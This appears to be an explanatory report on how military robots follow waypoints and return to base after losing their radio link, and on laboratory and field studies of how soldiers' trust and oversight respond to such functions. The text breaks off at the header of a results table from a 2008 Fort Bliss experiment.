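# Soldiers' trust in robots that navigate and return to base on their own, and what it means for oversight

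## What waypoint and return-to-base functions do

Military robots are uncrewed machines that armed forces use to scout, carry supplies, handle explosives and, in some cases, fire weapons. Ground robots move on wheels, tracks or legs, and most people call the flying ones drones. A remote operator controls them by radio or cable. Engineers have gradually moved parts of the operator's work into onboard software, and much of this effort has gone into driving tasks such as keeping a straight course, following a route and finding the way back when the radio fails.

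Although none of these functions chooses a target, they require a soldier to leave a robot alone for a while and accept the result. Trust and oversight therefore matter in practice well before anyone arms the robot.

### From driving to supervising

The simplest arrangement is teleoperation, in which the operator watches video from the robot and steers it continuously. *An evolutionary strategy for achieving autonomous navigation* (Gage, 1998) notes that bomb disposal and nuclear reactor maintenance had depended on it for years. The paper describes a programme, sponsored by the Pentagon research agency DARPA, to give foot soldiers a robot of about ten kilograms. *Enhancing Functionality and Autonomy in Man-Portable Robots* (Pacis, Everett and colleagues, 2004), from a US Navy laboratory in San Diego, describes driving by video as stressful even in favourable conditions, particularly with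 a small robot whose camera sits close to the ground. It also reports that every robot the US Department of Defense had deployed on operations by then was strictly teleoperated.

Six years later little had changed, at least for iRobot, a large supplier that made the PackBot used in Afghanistan and in bomb disposal. Its chief operating officer, the retired vice admiral Joseph Dyer, told the defence website Second Line of Defense in November 2010 that operators still had to drive the robot the whole way, even if the bomb they wanted to inspect was half a mile away (*Robots In Arms*, 2010). iRobot was therefore adding what he called "cruise control", which keeps the robot on its heading and at its speed until the operator gives another command.

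His other complaint was about lost link, when the operator's commands no longer reach the robot. A soldier then had to hike out to fetch the robot, crossing the ground it was meant to keep him off. iRobot responded with retro-traverse, a function that makes the robot retrace its recorded path until communications return. Dyer was describing his own company's products, and he did not say how often links failed or how far anyone walked. The problem itself is well documented, though. The patent *Method for automatic recovery of lost communications for unmanned ground robots* makes the related point that an operator who moves to restore the radio link may be putting himself in danger.

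In *Robots Roll Toward More Missions*, an undated article for SIGNAL magazine, Boland reports that the US Navy's Naval Sea Systems Command spent almost $8 million on upgrades for 248 bomb-disposal robots, or roughly $32,000 each. The robots were modified PackBot 510s, and the upgrades added a wide-angle camera, a thermal camera, satellite positioning, and software for retro-traverse and self-righting. Self-righting serves much the same purpose as retro-traverse, because it gets a flipped robot back on its tracks without a technician leaving cover. The article covers the purchase and what officials hoped for from it, so it is evidence that the Navy wanted these functions, but not of how technicians used them or whether they worked under pressure.

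Waypoint navigation goes further than cruise control. The operator sets points on a map or image, and the robot steers itself from one to the next. Return-to-base covers any function that takes a robot back to a stored place, or back along its earlier path, without a person steering. Retro-traverse is the form best suited to ground robots. Dyer described the trend as a move from driving one robot to supervising several. He compared it with his flying career. He estimated that pilots had once spent 80 percent of their time tending the aircraft and 20 percent on the mission, and that the proportions had since nearly reversed.

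### Trust, reliance and oversight

An operator supervising a robot needs some expectation of what it will do. Trust here means a person's expectation that the robot will do a given task properly when that person bears the consequences. Reliance is whether the person leaves the robot to act or takes the controls. An intervention is taking control from a robot that is acting on its own, or redirecting it.

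A technician's reliance on a function can differ from their trust in it. A technician who doubts that retro-traverse will bring the robot back may still use it, because the alternative is to walk past a bomb. Another may trust the function completely but drive by hand because a commander has ordered it. Counting interventions therefore measures trust only indirectly.

Calibrated trust matches how reliable the robot is at a given task in given conditions. A robot that comes back nine times out of ten across an open field may fail regularly in a street where buildings block the satellite signal, and an operator who expects the same reliability there trusts it too much. Someone who has only seen it in the street may trust it too little on open ground and tire himself out steering it by hand. Both errors weaken oversight, which is a person's ability and duty to understand, limit, stop and answer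 for what the robot does. To judge how much trust a navigation function deserves, an operator has to know roughly how it works and in what conditions it fails.

### How a robot follows waypoints

The operator first sets the route. In the Navy laboratory's system, the control unit showed live video next to an aerial photograph, and the operator picked waypoints on the photograph and sent them to the robot. *Robotic IED Detection Using Supervised Autonomy to Reduce Operator Stress and Fatigue* (Frederick, Rodgers and colleagues, 2024) describes a kit for the Husky, a vehicle that clears roads of improvised explosive devices. The kit offers teleoperation, cruise control, waypoint navigation in which the operator can correct errors, and a mode for placing waypoints directly on the video. (The publisher dates the paper to November 2024, but the work may be older.) In NREC's *EOD Robot Operator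 Assist*, a bomb-disposal project at Carnegie Mellon University, the operator only clicks on a destination. The software then plans the route, and the operator can take over at any time.

To follow a route, the robot needs an estimate of its own position. Satellite positioning such as GPS supplies one, but with two kinds of error, which Pacis and colleagues treated separately. They smoothed rapid jitter with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements, using readings from the drive motors and a stabilised compass. The filter could not remove slow drift, so the operator picked out a landmark in the robot's video, matched it to known map coordinates and sent the robot a correction.

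Jamming blocks the satellite signal, as does an ordinary roof. Spoofing, the use of false signals, is worse because the receiver keeps reporting a position. If the receiver places the robot thirty metres east of its true position, the robot will drive thirty metres west of its route while the operator's map shows it on the route. A safeguard that only checks for a missing position won't trigger. The operator can then catch the error only by comparing the video with the map, which few people do continuously once they have stopped steering.

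Robots that navigate by a recorded map avoid this weakness but have others. Spot, a four-legged robot, tracks its position relative to waypoints on a map that someone has already recorded. Its navigation service does not accept GPS as an input, according to Boston Dynamics' *Autonomy Technical Summary*. An operator can start the tracking by standing the robot near a visual marker from the original recording. The manufacturer warns that Spot may get lost on the way and calls recovering from this a key part of a robust system.

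Next, the robot has to detect obstacles. A common method divides the ground into a grid of square cells and gives each cell a probability that something occupies it. The robot updates these probabilities with data from a laser scanner or a pair of cameras as it moves. Obstacles that the sensor misses don't appear in the grid. Holes are the classic example, because a ditch sends back little for a laser to measure and is therefore much harder to detect than a wall. Charles Shoemaker of the Army Research Laboratory named holes as a difficulty at a 2004 workshop, whose proceedings the National Research Council published as *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005).

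Small robots at the time could not practically carry the standard laser scanner, which weighed ten pounds and drew twenty watts. A PackBot fitted with one laboratory's laser and camera system ran for only twenty minutes, against about four hours for a typical portable robot. Pacis and colleagues concluded that such robots could follow waypoints but could not realistically avoid obstacles between them. An operator who watched one follow its route across a car park might easily have assumed that it could also detect a bollard. Sensors have since become light enough for drones to carry. Hovermap, a current laser mapping unit made by the Australian company Emesent, rides on a drone and handles navigation on board.

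With a position and a grid, the software can choose a path. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, whose code the Navy laboratory adopted, used a vote. The software considers a fixed set of curved paths, or arcs, that the robot could drive next. Each active behaviour (heading for the waypoint, avoiding obstacles and so on) gives every arc a score and may veto any of them. For an arc *a* and *n* behaviours the total is

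V(a) = v₁(a) + v₂(a) + … + vₙ(a),

and the robot drives the arc with the highest total among those without a veto. Take an invented example. The waypoint behaviour gives 10 to going straight, 6 to bearing left and 2 to bearing right. The obstacle behaviour has found a wall ahead: it vetoes straight on, and gives 5 to the left and 8 to the right. Left wins by 11 to 10, although the obstacle behaviour on its own would have gone right. An operator watching from a distance sees the turn and not the scores, which helps to explain why a sound manoeuvre can look like a fault and provoke an intervention.

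This scheme fails at a blocked path when the software has vetoed every arc or the robot keeps finding short detours that lead it in a circle, so the design needs a rule for giving up. In Gage's version, the operator set several rules in advance: how close counts as arrival, how long or how far the robot may travel after losing sight of its goal, and a time limit in case it gets caught in a loop. To prevent collisions, engineers at the Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory had their software calculate, many times a second, the last moment at which braking would still work. The robot therefore stopped at the same distance from an obstacle whatever its initial speed. Pacis and colleagues report that this predictability improved trust in studies with human operators, but they give no sample or figures, so the claim is suggestive at most.

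Some current systems request help instead of merely stopping. DroneDeploy's *Missions*, documentation for software that runs Spot remotely, describes a robot that publishes a question when a problem requires a human choice, and the user sends back an answer. This works only if the radio is working and the software has detected the problem. Gage had anticipated undetected errors, so in his design the robot periodically sent the operator images with the goal marked on them. A person could then notice that the robot was lost even when the software had not detected it.

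Shoemaker reported 600 kilometres of runs with experimental army vehicles, which drove themselves for 93 percent of the distance at Fort Indiantown Gap and 96 percent in an urban area. People drove the rest, roughly 24 to 42 kilometres of the total. Measured by time, the autonomous share was lower, about 88 percent, and interventions lasted one to three minutes. The two measures differ because difficult places take up a larger share of a run's time than of its distance, so an operator who hears "96 percent" will be needed more than 4 percent of the time. These are a developer's figures from 2004, without a breakdown of what caused the interventions.

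### How a robot comes back

Return-to-base starts with detecting that the link has been lost. Silence alone is not enough evidence, because the operator may simply not be sending commands, so systems send regular signals and watch for gaps. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot used on many civil vehicles, treats the driver's handset and the ground station as separate links. According to ArduPilot's *Failsafes*, the vehicle registers a lost handset when signals stop or the throttle reading falls below a set value, and a lost ground station when the station's "heartbeat" messages stop arriving. Lavrenov, Su and Magid (2018) built a similar detector for a ground robot by analysing incoming data packets. Such checks may never start. On an ArduPilot vehicle that has not yet connected to a ground station, the ground-station failsafe stays inactive whatever the settings.

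After detecting a lost link, the robot waits before it responds. ArduPilot's default wait for the ground-station link is five seconds. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, from the manual for a fixed-wing drone, gives sixty. If the wait is short, a robot passing behind a building turns round needlessly, and an operator who sees this happen often may switch the function off. If the wait is long, the robot continues with nobody in control. A drone flying at twenty metres a second covers 1.2 kilometres in a minute. In Emesent's *Return to Home*, a pause comes after the return has been triggered. The drone holds its position for ten seconds, and the operator can abort during that time.

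Someone has to choose beforehand what happens when the wait runs out. ArduPilot's ground vehicles can stay put, drive home directly, retrace their path or take no action in response. Another setting makes a vehicle on an automatic mission ignore the lost ground station and continue. For drones, *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, from the documentation for PX4, another open-source autopilot, lists options to hold, return, land, disarm, terminate or disable the response. Whether a robot comes back after losing the link therefore depends on its settings. Two robots that look identical may behave in opposite ways, and the soldier holding the controller may not be the person who chose the settings.

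The retracing itself is simple in outline. A patent titled *Autonomous behaviors for a remote vehicle* sets out one method:

- While the link is up, the robot stores its position and the time as a list of waypoints. A related patent keeps them a minimum time and distance apart.
- When the control signal stops, the software joins the stored points into a path in reverse order, newest first.
- The robot drives back along this path until the signal returns, and the software records the time at which the retracing ended.

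The return-to-base function is much older than the small robots that now have it. *Demonstration of Retro-Traverse Using a Semi-Autonomous Land Vehicle* describes a Jeep Cherokee that Sandia National Laboratories equipped so that an operator could drive it to a destination by remote control and then order it to return by itself. Murphy and Legowik, in *GPS Aided Retrotraverse For Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, did the same with a Humvee. They combined satellite positioning with inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's movement, and used a laser imager to detect obstacles such as another vehicle on the path.

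The central weakness of retracing is that the path may no longer be clear. Since the robot recorded it, someone may have parked a vehicle on it, shut a door or brought down a wall. Sensors do not always detect such changes. In heavy dust, Hovermap falls back on retracing its path for thirty metres or until it gets home, and Emesent warns that during this time it cannot register new obstacles that have moved into the way. Gage pointed out that a ground robot reversing along its track may also have its best sensors pointing the wrong way.

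Storage also limits retracing. ArduPilot's *Smart RTL Mode* (RTL stands for "return to launch") describes how the autopilot simplifies the path by turning curves into straight lines and prunes it by cutting out loops. The autopilot stores at most 500 points, which take up about 15 kilobytes. When the memory fills, retracing switches off and the ground station displays a message. Retracing is also unavailable if the vehicle lacked a good position estimate when the operator armed it. If the link is later lost while retracing is unavailable, the vehicle follows its fallback setting, and one of the two options sends it straight home across whatever lies in between. Pruning cuts between stretches of path that pass within a set distance of each other, so a large setting could in principle join two stretches on opposite sides of a thin wall.

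Under Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service*, Spot walks back along its path but never goes beyond a set straight-line distance from where it began the return. If the route home goes outside that circle, as a hairpin route can, the robot will not reach its destination. What it does next depends on whether it has regained contact with a user.

Retracing is not always the best way to recover a signal. *When Good Comms Go Bad*, a paper on robot teams, compared retracing with three other behaviours: moving to higher ground, moving into open space and moving towards the last known position of the nearest teammate. The best choice depends on why the link failed. Retracing makes sense if the robot drove behind a hill, since the signal was good a minute earlier. If the operator's radio has broken or a jammer has just come on, the robot may go all the way back without regaining contact.

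### Drones, home points and taking back control

Most drones return in a straight line instead of retracing their route, which usually works because they can climb over obstacles. In the default described in PX4's *Return Mode (Generic Vehicle)*, a multicopter rises to a minimum altitude (60 metres unless someone changes it), flies to its stored home point or to a pre-set alternative called a rally point, whichever is closer, descends to 30 metres and lands. The minimum altitude must be higher than every obstacle along the way. Newer versions of the software also steer round forbidden zones on the way back, but PX4 warns that an operator may wrongly believe the drone can reach home from everywhere inside the permitted area. The error appears only when the return begins, and the drone then flies directly.

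The home point is a fixed set of coordinates, so it does not move with the unit. A drone that launches from a truck and returns an hour later may land accurately in a field that is now empty or held by the enemy. Rally points help if someone has updated them. This is less of a problem for a ground robot on retro-traverse, as long as it stops when it regains the signal, because it may come within range of its operator's radio before it reaches the old starting point.

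Losing the position estimate is a more serious problem for a drone than for a ground robot. PX4 does not allow a flying vehicle to enter return mode without one, and Hovermap lands on the spot if it loses both its map-based and its satellite navigation. A ground robot in the same state can stop and wait, using little battery. It is safe there in the engineering sense, but someone may still have to retrieve it, which was Dyer's original complaint. In other respects, driving on the ground is harder than flying. Participants at the 2004 workshop noted that it requires more detailed imagery because the surroundings change more and are less certain. The main contrast is between cluttered and open space. Emesent's drones, which work underground, follow their explored trail home for the same reason ground robots do, because the direct line may not be clear.

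Designs differ in how they return control to a person. In the patent's method, the robot stops retracing as soon as the control signal reappears. In ArduPilot, the user has to move a mode switch or change the mode from the ground station. A PX4 multicopter returns control when the pilot moves the stick fast enough, by default about half its travel in half a second, unless the current emergency state prevents it. An automatic handover may stop the robot at the edge of radio range when the operator has looked away, and a manual one may leave the operator pushing a stick that does nothing. Soldiers who change between systems have to relearn the handover because experience with one system is a poor guide to another.

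Current civil manuals show what the technology offers, but not how any army configures its vehicles. The default settings also make little allowance for the scale of jamming that vehicles have faced in wartime.

### Navigation and the "critical functions"

In everyday speech, "autonomous" describes both a robot that drives itself to a grid reference and one that picks a person to shoot. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) separates them by function, using the term "critical functions" for selecting and attacking targets. It used the term in the title of a March 2016 expert meeting, and its report *Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes an incremental increase of autonomy in those functions specifically. Its position paper *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* lists flight, navigation, surveillance and targeting as separate functions that software may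 control on the same machine. The ICRC's immediate concern in that paper is limited to weapons with autonomy in selecting and attacking targets.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and engages them, meaning that it applies force to them, without human intervention after activation. The ICRC states that autonomy in navigation does not by itself bring a weapon under this definition, and neither does "locking on" to a target that a person has already defined. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, as quoted in Sari (2026), also bases its definition on whether a system can "select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator.

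One robot can have both kinds of function. The Navy laboratory's research robot ROBART III had the path-voting software described above and a non-lethal gun that fired simulated darts or rubber bullets. The laboratory planned for the robot to scan with its cameras for a class of objects it had been taught, zoom in on their weak points and aim the gun automatically, while an operator supervised the firing. The navigation software played no part in recognising the objects. A perfect record on waypoints would have shown that the robot could estimate its position and avoid furniture, but not whether it could tell one class of object from another.

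An ArduPilot setting lets a vehicle finish its mission after losing its link to the ground station. This is convenient on a survey rover, but on an armed vehicle whose targeting software stayed active, it would leave the operator unable to call off an attack. Proposed legal limits on autonomous weapons include requirements for supervision and deactivation for this reason.

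## Models of trust and laboratory tests of them

### Calibrated trust

Much of the research on trust in robots takes its definitions from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of older automation such as autopilots and factory controllers. The review treats trust as an attitude held under uncertainty and vulnerability, and reliance as behaviour.

In their account, poorly calibrated trust tends to lead to misuse, in which people rely on automation where it will fail, or disuse, in which they reject automation that would have worked. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. Their example of disuse is paper mills where operators refused to use automated controllers.

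Resolution and specificity also affect how well trust fits the machine. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. An operator who feels equally sure of a robot that returns 99 times in 100 and one that returns 80 times in 100 has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A technician with high functional specificity may trust a robot to retrace its path but doubt that it can detect a ditch, while one with low specificity has a single level of trust for the whole machine. With high temporal specificity, trust also changes with the conditions, such as when dust blocks the laser.

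Lee and See describe three kinds of information on which people base trust: the automation's record (performance), how it works (process) and what its designers built it to do (purpose). Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. If a soldier knows only that the robot has always come back, then the first time it stops behind a parked truck, he can't tell whether it is broken or its path is blocked. A soldier who knows that it retraces stored points could have predicted the stop, and has less reason to lose trust in it elsewhere.

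One of the experiments in the review suggests that natural sceptics are not the best people to supervise automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures, compared with 18.7 percent for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, but they present this as a possibility for further research.

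### Why failures usually count for more

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, drew on three findings from earlier experiments: trust at one moment depends heavily on trust just before, it stabilizes with repeated use, and a failure usually changes it more than a success does.

One reason for the imbalance is that a failure can be stronger evidence about a robot than a success. Suppose a soldier doesn't know whether a robot fails on one trip in a hundred or one in ten. He learns little from a successful return, because the better robot returns 99 percent of the time and the worse one 90 percent. A failure is much stronger evidence because it is ten times as likely with the worse robot. The consequences also differ, since a successful return saves some effort, while a failure may mean losing the robot or sending someone to fetch it. Giving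 failures more weight is therefore not irrational in itself, though a person can overdo it. If everyone expected the robot to fail, a success would be more informative.

### The Beta model

Guo and Yang turned the three regularities into a formula. They describe a person's trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a Beta distribution, a probability curve whose shape depends on two positive numbers. They call these alpha and beta; here they are *a* and *b*. The predicted level of trust is the mean of the curve:

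expected trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed weight to *a*, and each failure adds a separate fixed weight to *b*. The starting values of *a* and *b* represent the person's attitude before the first task. All four numbers differ from person to person, and the model estimates them from the trust people report.

A hypothetical operator starts with *a* = *b* = 2 and gives each success a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 3. Her trust begins at 2/4, or 0.50. Ten good returns raise *a* to 12 and her trust to 12/14, or 0.86. One failure then raises *b* to 5 and lowers her trust to 12/17, or 0.71. She needs 18 more successes to get back to 0.86 (30/35).

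Trust recovers fully when *a* and *b* return to their old ratio. The number of successes this takes is the failure weight divided by the success weight, times the old ratio of *a* to *b*, which here is 3 × 6 = 18. In this model, a longer record of good returns reduces the drop in trust after a failure but lengthens the recovery. Had the robot failed after a hundred good returns instead of ten, trust would have dropped only from 0.98 to 0.95, but full recovery would have taken 153 successes.

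The weights only partly explain why a failure changes trust more than a success does. Even if the operator gave successes and failures an equal weight of 1, a failure after ten good returns would lower her trust by about 0.06, while another success would raise it by about 0.01, because trust that is already high has little room to rise.

Guo and Yang also derive the level at which trust settles. For a robot that succeeds on a share *r* of its tasks, with success weight *s* and failure weight *f*, the level is

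r·s / (r·s + (1 − r)·f).

With equal weights this is *r*. With weights of 1 and 3, trust in a robot that returns nine times in ten settles at 0.75, however long the operator works with it. If the trust score is read as an estimate of reliability, she never becomes calibrated. But the score may also reflect how serious a failure would be for her, in which case the gap between 0.75 and 0.9 is not an error.

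A more serious weakness is the assumption that reliability stays constant. Suppose the operator has seen a hundred good returns in open country when her unit moves into a town under heavy jamming, where the robot fails on half its trips. After ten trips there, five of them failures, the formula still puts her trust at 0.86, though it would eventually settle at 0.25. A real operator would probably react sooner because she knows she has moved, but the model has no term for that knowledge and so lacks what Lee and See call temporal specificity.

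To test the model, Guo and Yang used existing data from 39 people who had worked with four simulated drones on a surveillance task. The participants steered with a joystick and looked for threats in the drones' images, helped by automatic alerts that were set to be 70, 80 or 90 percent reliable. They reported their trust after each of 100 trials. The model learned from 38 people's data and predicted the remaining person's trust, using ten reports from a training session and then one report every ten trials. Its average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. The comparison somewhat favours the new model, because the researchers had altered the older ones to use only the robot's record and not people's behaviour, such as interventions.

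For most participants, failures did carry more weight. But the model fitted some people less well than others. Some participants' trust rose and fell in ways the formula could not reproduce, and four reported very low trust almost throughout. An army that fitted the model to an average soldier would predict trust poorly in both groups. It would also have to keep asking soldiers how much they trusted the robot, because the model's error grew from 0.059 with a report every two trials to 0.085 with one every 25. The failures in this experiment were mistaken threat alerts, so the data support the form of the model but do not provide weights for a robot that fails to return to base.

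An experiment with navigation also found that trust grew with use. Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, had 20 students and staff at a British university search for a disaster victim with a simulated Husky, the type of vehicle that carries the road-clearing kit described earlier. Participants could drive it by joypad or click on a map and have it drive there itself. For ten of them, only the person could switch between the two modes, and for the other ten, the software could switch as well. Each person did the same task five times, with 30 seconds of artificial noise added to the robot's laser readings each time. Trust rose over the trials, especially in the group whose software could switch modes. But participants were also learning the course and the controls, so the increase cannot be attributed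 entirely to the robot's record.

When trust is measured also matters. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (Dekarske, Bales and colleagues, 2024), 65 people with an average age under 20 directed a simulated robot arm that sorted blocks on a space station. One version of its software always put the block in the right place, and the other did so half the time. Participants could move a trust slider whenever they liked. The timing of their ratings depended mainly on how far the robot had got with its task, and they said afterwards that its performance or the outcome had guided the ratings. The Beta model assumes that the person learns the outcome immediately, but when a robot is returning through a wood, the outcome may be twenty minutes away.

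Soldiers also form opinions of robots they have never used. Lee and See count reputation and gossip among the sources of trust, and *TIP* (2023), a model for teams of several people and several robots, extends the Beta formula to cover them. In the model, a person compares a teammate's trust in the robot with his own earlier trust and adjusts his own accordingly. The model assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully and can express it as a single number. Neither is certain in a platoon, where a sergeant's "it's fine" may refer to a different task on different ground. A soldier who hears about the same failure from two others may also count it twice.

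Other researchers have used the formula to decide what a robot should recommend. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes two experiments in which a total of 54 people searched a simulated town for gunmen. At each building, software advised them whether to send in an armoured robot first, which took about 15 seconds but prevented injury. The model counts advice as a success if it turned out at least as well as the alternative, so a sensible warning about a building that proves empty counts as a failure. In the experiment where the software began with no information about people's priorities, adapting its advice to those priorities raised trust, but the team's measured performance stayed the same. The adapted advice may well have suited people better, but a commander would have been wrong to take the higher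 trust as a sign of better searching.

### What a clean record proves

The Beta model describes how people's trust changes. Elementary statistics can answer the separate question of how much trust a clean record justifies.

If a robot fails on a fraction *p* of its trips, and the trips are independent, the chance of *n* trips without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 trips, this chance is 5 percent when *p* is 0.0295. A hundred trips without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A robot with a higher failure rate could also produce this record, but the chance is less than 5 percent. For larger numbers of trips, the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trips.

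The hypothetical operator's trust had risen to 0.86 after ten trips without a failure, but at 95 percent confidence, that record is consistent with a failure rate as high as 26 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent at the same confidence would take about 300 trips without a failure, or five months for a unit that makes two trips a day.

All of this holds only if the chance of failure was the same on each trip and will be the same on the next. That chance depends on terrain, weather, satellite reception, load, software version and settings. Ten runs down one track on one afternoon share most of these conditions, so they provide less evidence than ten separate tests. An opponent can also change the chance of failure suddenly by switching on a jammer.

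The trips must also have tested the function in question. Retro-traverse starts only when the link fails. If that happens on one trip in twenty, a hundred successful trips include five tests of it, and five successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45 percent. Interventions can also hide failures. An operator who takes over whenever the robot hesitates will record no failures, but she won't learn what the robot would have done in the cases that worried her. A useful record therefore lists every intervention and uses a definition of failure chosen in advance.

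### Errors, explanations and self-assessment

Vulnerability is part of Lee and See's definition of trust, yet the people in laboratory experiments had little to lose. Most were civilians, including students, university staff, online workers and members of the public. The drone operators in Guo and Yang's data received ten dollars and a bonus of up to five. Danger could change the results in either direction. Soldiers might forgive a failure less easily when it could have killed them, or they might keep using a poor robot because walking ahead themselves would be worse.

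The US Army tested whether explanations preserve trust when a robot makes mistakes. The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes the experiment, which Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020) published as *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*. Participants watched several simulated infantry squads cross a training course with a small ground robot. The simulated soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot occasionally misread a situation and did the wrong thing. The robot always displayed the reasons for its actions and their expected outcome, and in some trials it also displayed the logic behind its decisions.

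Reliability strongly affected trust whichever display people saw. Those who saw an error trusted the robot less than those who never saw one, and rated its reliability lower even when it made no more mistakes. The ratings recovered slowly, much as the Beta model would predict, but people's confidence in their own judgement of the robot stayed lower for the rest of the trials. The fuller explanations raised trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

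The Army's account gives no sample size or statistics, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size. The participants also only watched the robot and did not depend on it. A higher trust score was not necessarily better, because if the robot was unreliable, a display that left people wary of it did no harm.

An earlier experiment in the same project, reported in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), also gives little support to the idea that more information means more trust. Three groups, totaling 45 college students, monitored the simulated robot. The first group saw its current status, the second also saw its reasoning, and the third saw status, reasoning and a projection of what would happen next. Students filled in a trust survey before and after, and only the second group's score rose. The groups' answers to questions about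 the situation did not differ significantly, so there was no sign that students with more information understood the robot better.

A more practical approach is to have the robot estimate beforehand how well it will do. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tried this with 155 people online. Each participant had to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal, and could switch between driving it and letting it drive itself at any time. Obstacles blocked the robot, debris knocked it off course when it was driving itself, and driving into a crater ended the task.

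Before a task, the software ran 100 simulations and used the results to rate its confidence in reaching the goal with one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants got these reports, and others got labels picked at random. Everybody also did some tasks with no report. Separately, some participants had a robot that drove well, and others had one that chose its moves at random half the time.

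Teams failed significantly less often with informed reports than with none. They also gave up more often, perhaps because they learned from a bad report that the task was hard. Stated trust was slightly higher with informed reports, but the difference was not statistically significant. The robot's actual driving had a large effect on stated trust, which agrees with the Army's result. The statistical tests appear to count repeated tasks by the same person as separate observations, which would make the findings look more certain than they are.

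Conlon and colleagues also measured reliance by subtracting the participant's moves from the robot's and dividing by the total. If the robot makes 30 moves and the person 10, the score is 0.5. Participants drove the robot themselves more after a bad report and less after a good one, so the reports changed what they did even though their stated trust barely changed. They also tended to follow the random reports, so a robot that wrongly reports "very good" before entering a minefield could do more harm than one that reports nothing.

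The payment rules had some influence on these choices. Participants lost five points for a failed task, three for giving up, and a tenth of a point for each manual move, so thirty manual moves lost them as many points as giving up. The trade-off is very different for a soldier, who must weigh losing a robot against spending a few minutes steering it.

### Silence and trust repair

The experiment most like a lost link took place in a former department store in Bristol in December 2023. For *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024), Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues recruited 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter. About a third of the 22 had limited experience with robots and the rest had none. Each played a firefighter checking a building for gas leaks with two small wheeled robots. Participants scanned codes on the walls with a tablet, and at some codes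 they had to call a robot over and wait while it did its own scan. They believed the robots were autonomous, but two experimenters were steering them.

Everything worked for half the participants, but for the other half, communications went down from the third minute to the sixth. The tablet displayed a warning of a possible communications problem, and anyone who then called a robot was told only that it was "unavailable". Meanwhile, the robots kept moving along their route in plain sight. The tablet then showed that communications were back, and the robots responded again.

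After the task, trust was significantly lower in the group with the outage. These participants sent about 18 messages to one robot and 17 to the other, compared with roughly 7 and 5 in the other group. They took an average of 8 minutes 28 seconds, compared with 6 minutes 15 seconds, and did more scans alone. But they completed about 4.4 scans per person together with a robot, which was not significantly different from the other group's 4.9. Reliance largely held up despite the lower trust, probably because some of the codes required a robot. A supervisor who looked only at completed scans would have missed the loss of trust.

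Participants interpreted the robots' silence in widely different ways. Some assumed a signal fault, others thought the robots had more important work, and a few found them rude or selfish. One participant first suspected a communications error but began to doubt the robots' integrity after three or four unanswered calls. The tablet's message probably contributed to these different interpretations, since "unavailable" could mean either busy or cut off. A ground robot that turns round under retro-traverse would also not respond to its operator, so it seems worth displaying the cause and the robot's next action. However, the experiment did not compare messages, so it cannot show which wording works.

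Participants also saw nonexistent differences between the robots. Some called one robot much slower than the other, although the two had identical hardware and moved at about the same speed. People mostly worked with the one that happened to be travelling in their direction. Others trusted the robots from the start because a university had brought them. Participants had too little experience to judge the robots by their performance record, as they could later, so they relied heavily on first impressions.

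In the interviews, most people thought trust could recover if the robot communicated or explained itself properly. One said their trust had risen again once the robots responded, though not to its old level. Another described "half trust", because the robot had shown that it could cut out for a long time. Others said their trust had not recovered at all when service returned. Milivojevic and colleagues surveyed trust only before and after the whole task, so their figures cannot separate the fall during the outage from any recovery afterwards. The evidence that trust recovered comes from what people remembered a few minutes later, after two or three minutes of normal service. The experiment was too short to show whether trust would have come back over a week of good returns.

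## Field experiments in which operators could take over

Participants in the Bristol experiment could call a robot or carry on without it, but could not steer it. When operators can take the controls, researchers can see when they do so, how long it takes and whether the robot does better afterwards. Few experiments of this kind have used full-sized military vehicles. The US Army ran one of the more detailed ones in September 2008 at Fort Bliss, Texas.

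### Thirteen tank crewmen at Fort Bliss

In *Robotics Collaboration Army Technology Objective Capstone Soldier Experiment*, Alban, Cosenzo and colleagues report how thirteen soldiers controlled an unmanned vehicle in three ways. All were male tank drivers aged 20 to 31. Each sat at a workstation in the back of a modified Stryker armoured vehicle while someone else drove it. From there he controlled the unmanned vehicle, which was smaller and had four wheels, using its video and a map. The course was about 3.3 kilometres long and followed desert tracks between dunes, with a speed limit of 16 kilometres an hour. The soldier had to finish as fast as possible, keep to a given route and avoid cones and barrels. He also had to leave the route to read a sign and then return to it.

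In the first mode, teleoperation, the soldier drove with a joystick, an accelerator and a brake. In the second, the vehicle followed the route by itself. When it met an obstacle, the soldier had to stop it, take over with the same controls, and then hand control back. In the third, the soldier intervened by swinging a "steerable waypoint", a point 20 to 60 metres ahead of the vehicle, to the left or right. The software still chose the path to that point, and the vehicle did not have to stop. Each soldier completed six missions, two in each mode.

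| Average result | Teleoperation | Autonomy, intervening by teleoperation | Autonomy, intervening by steerable waypoint |
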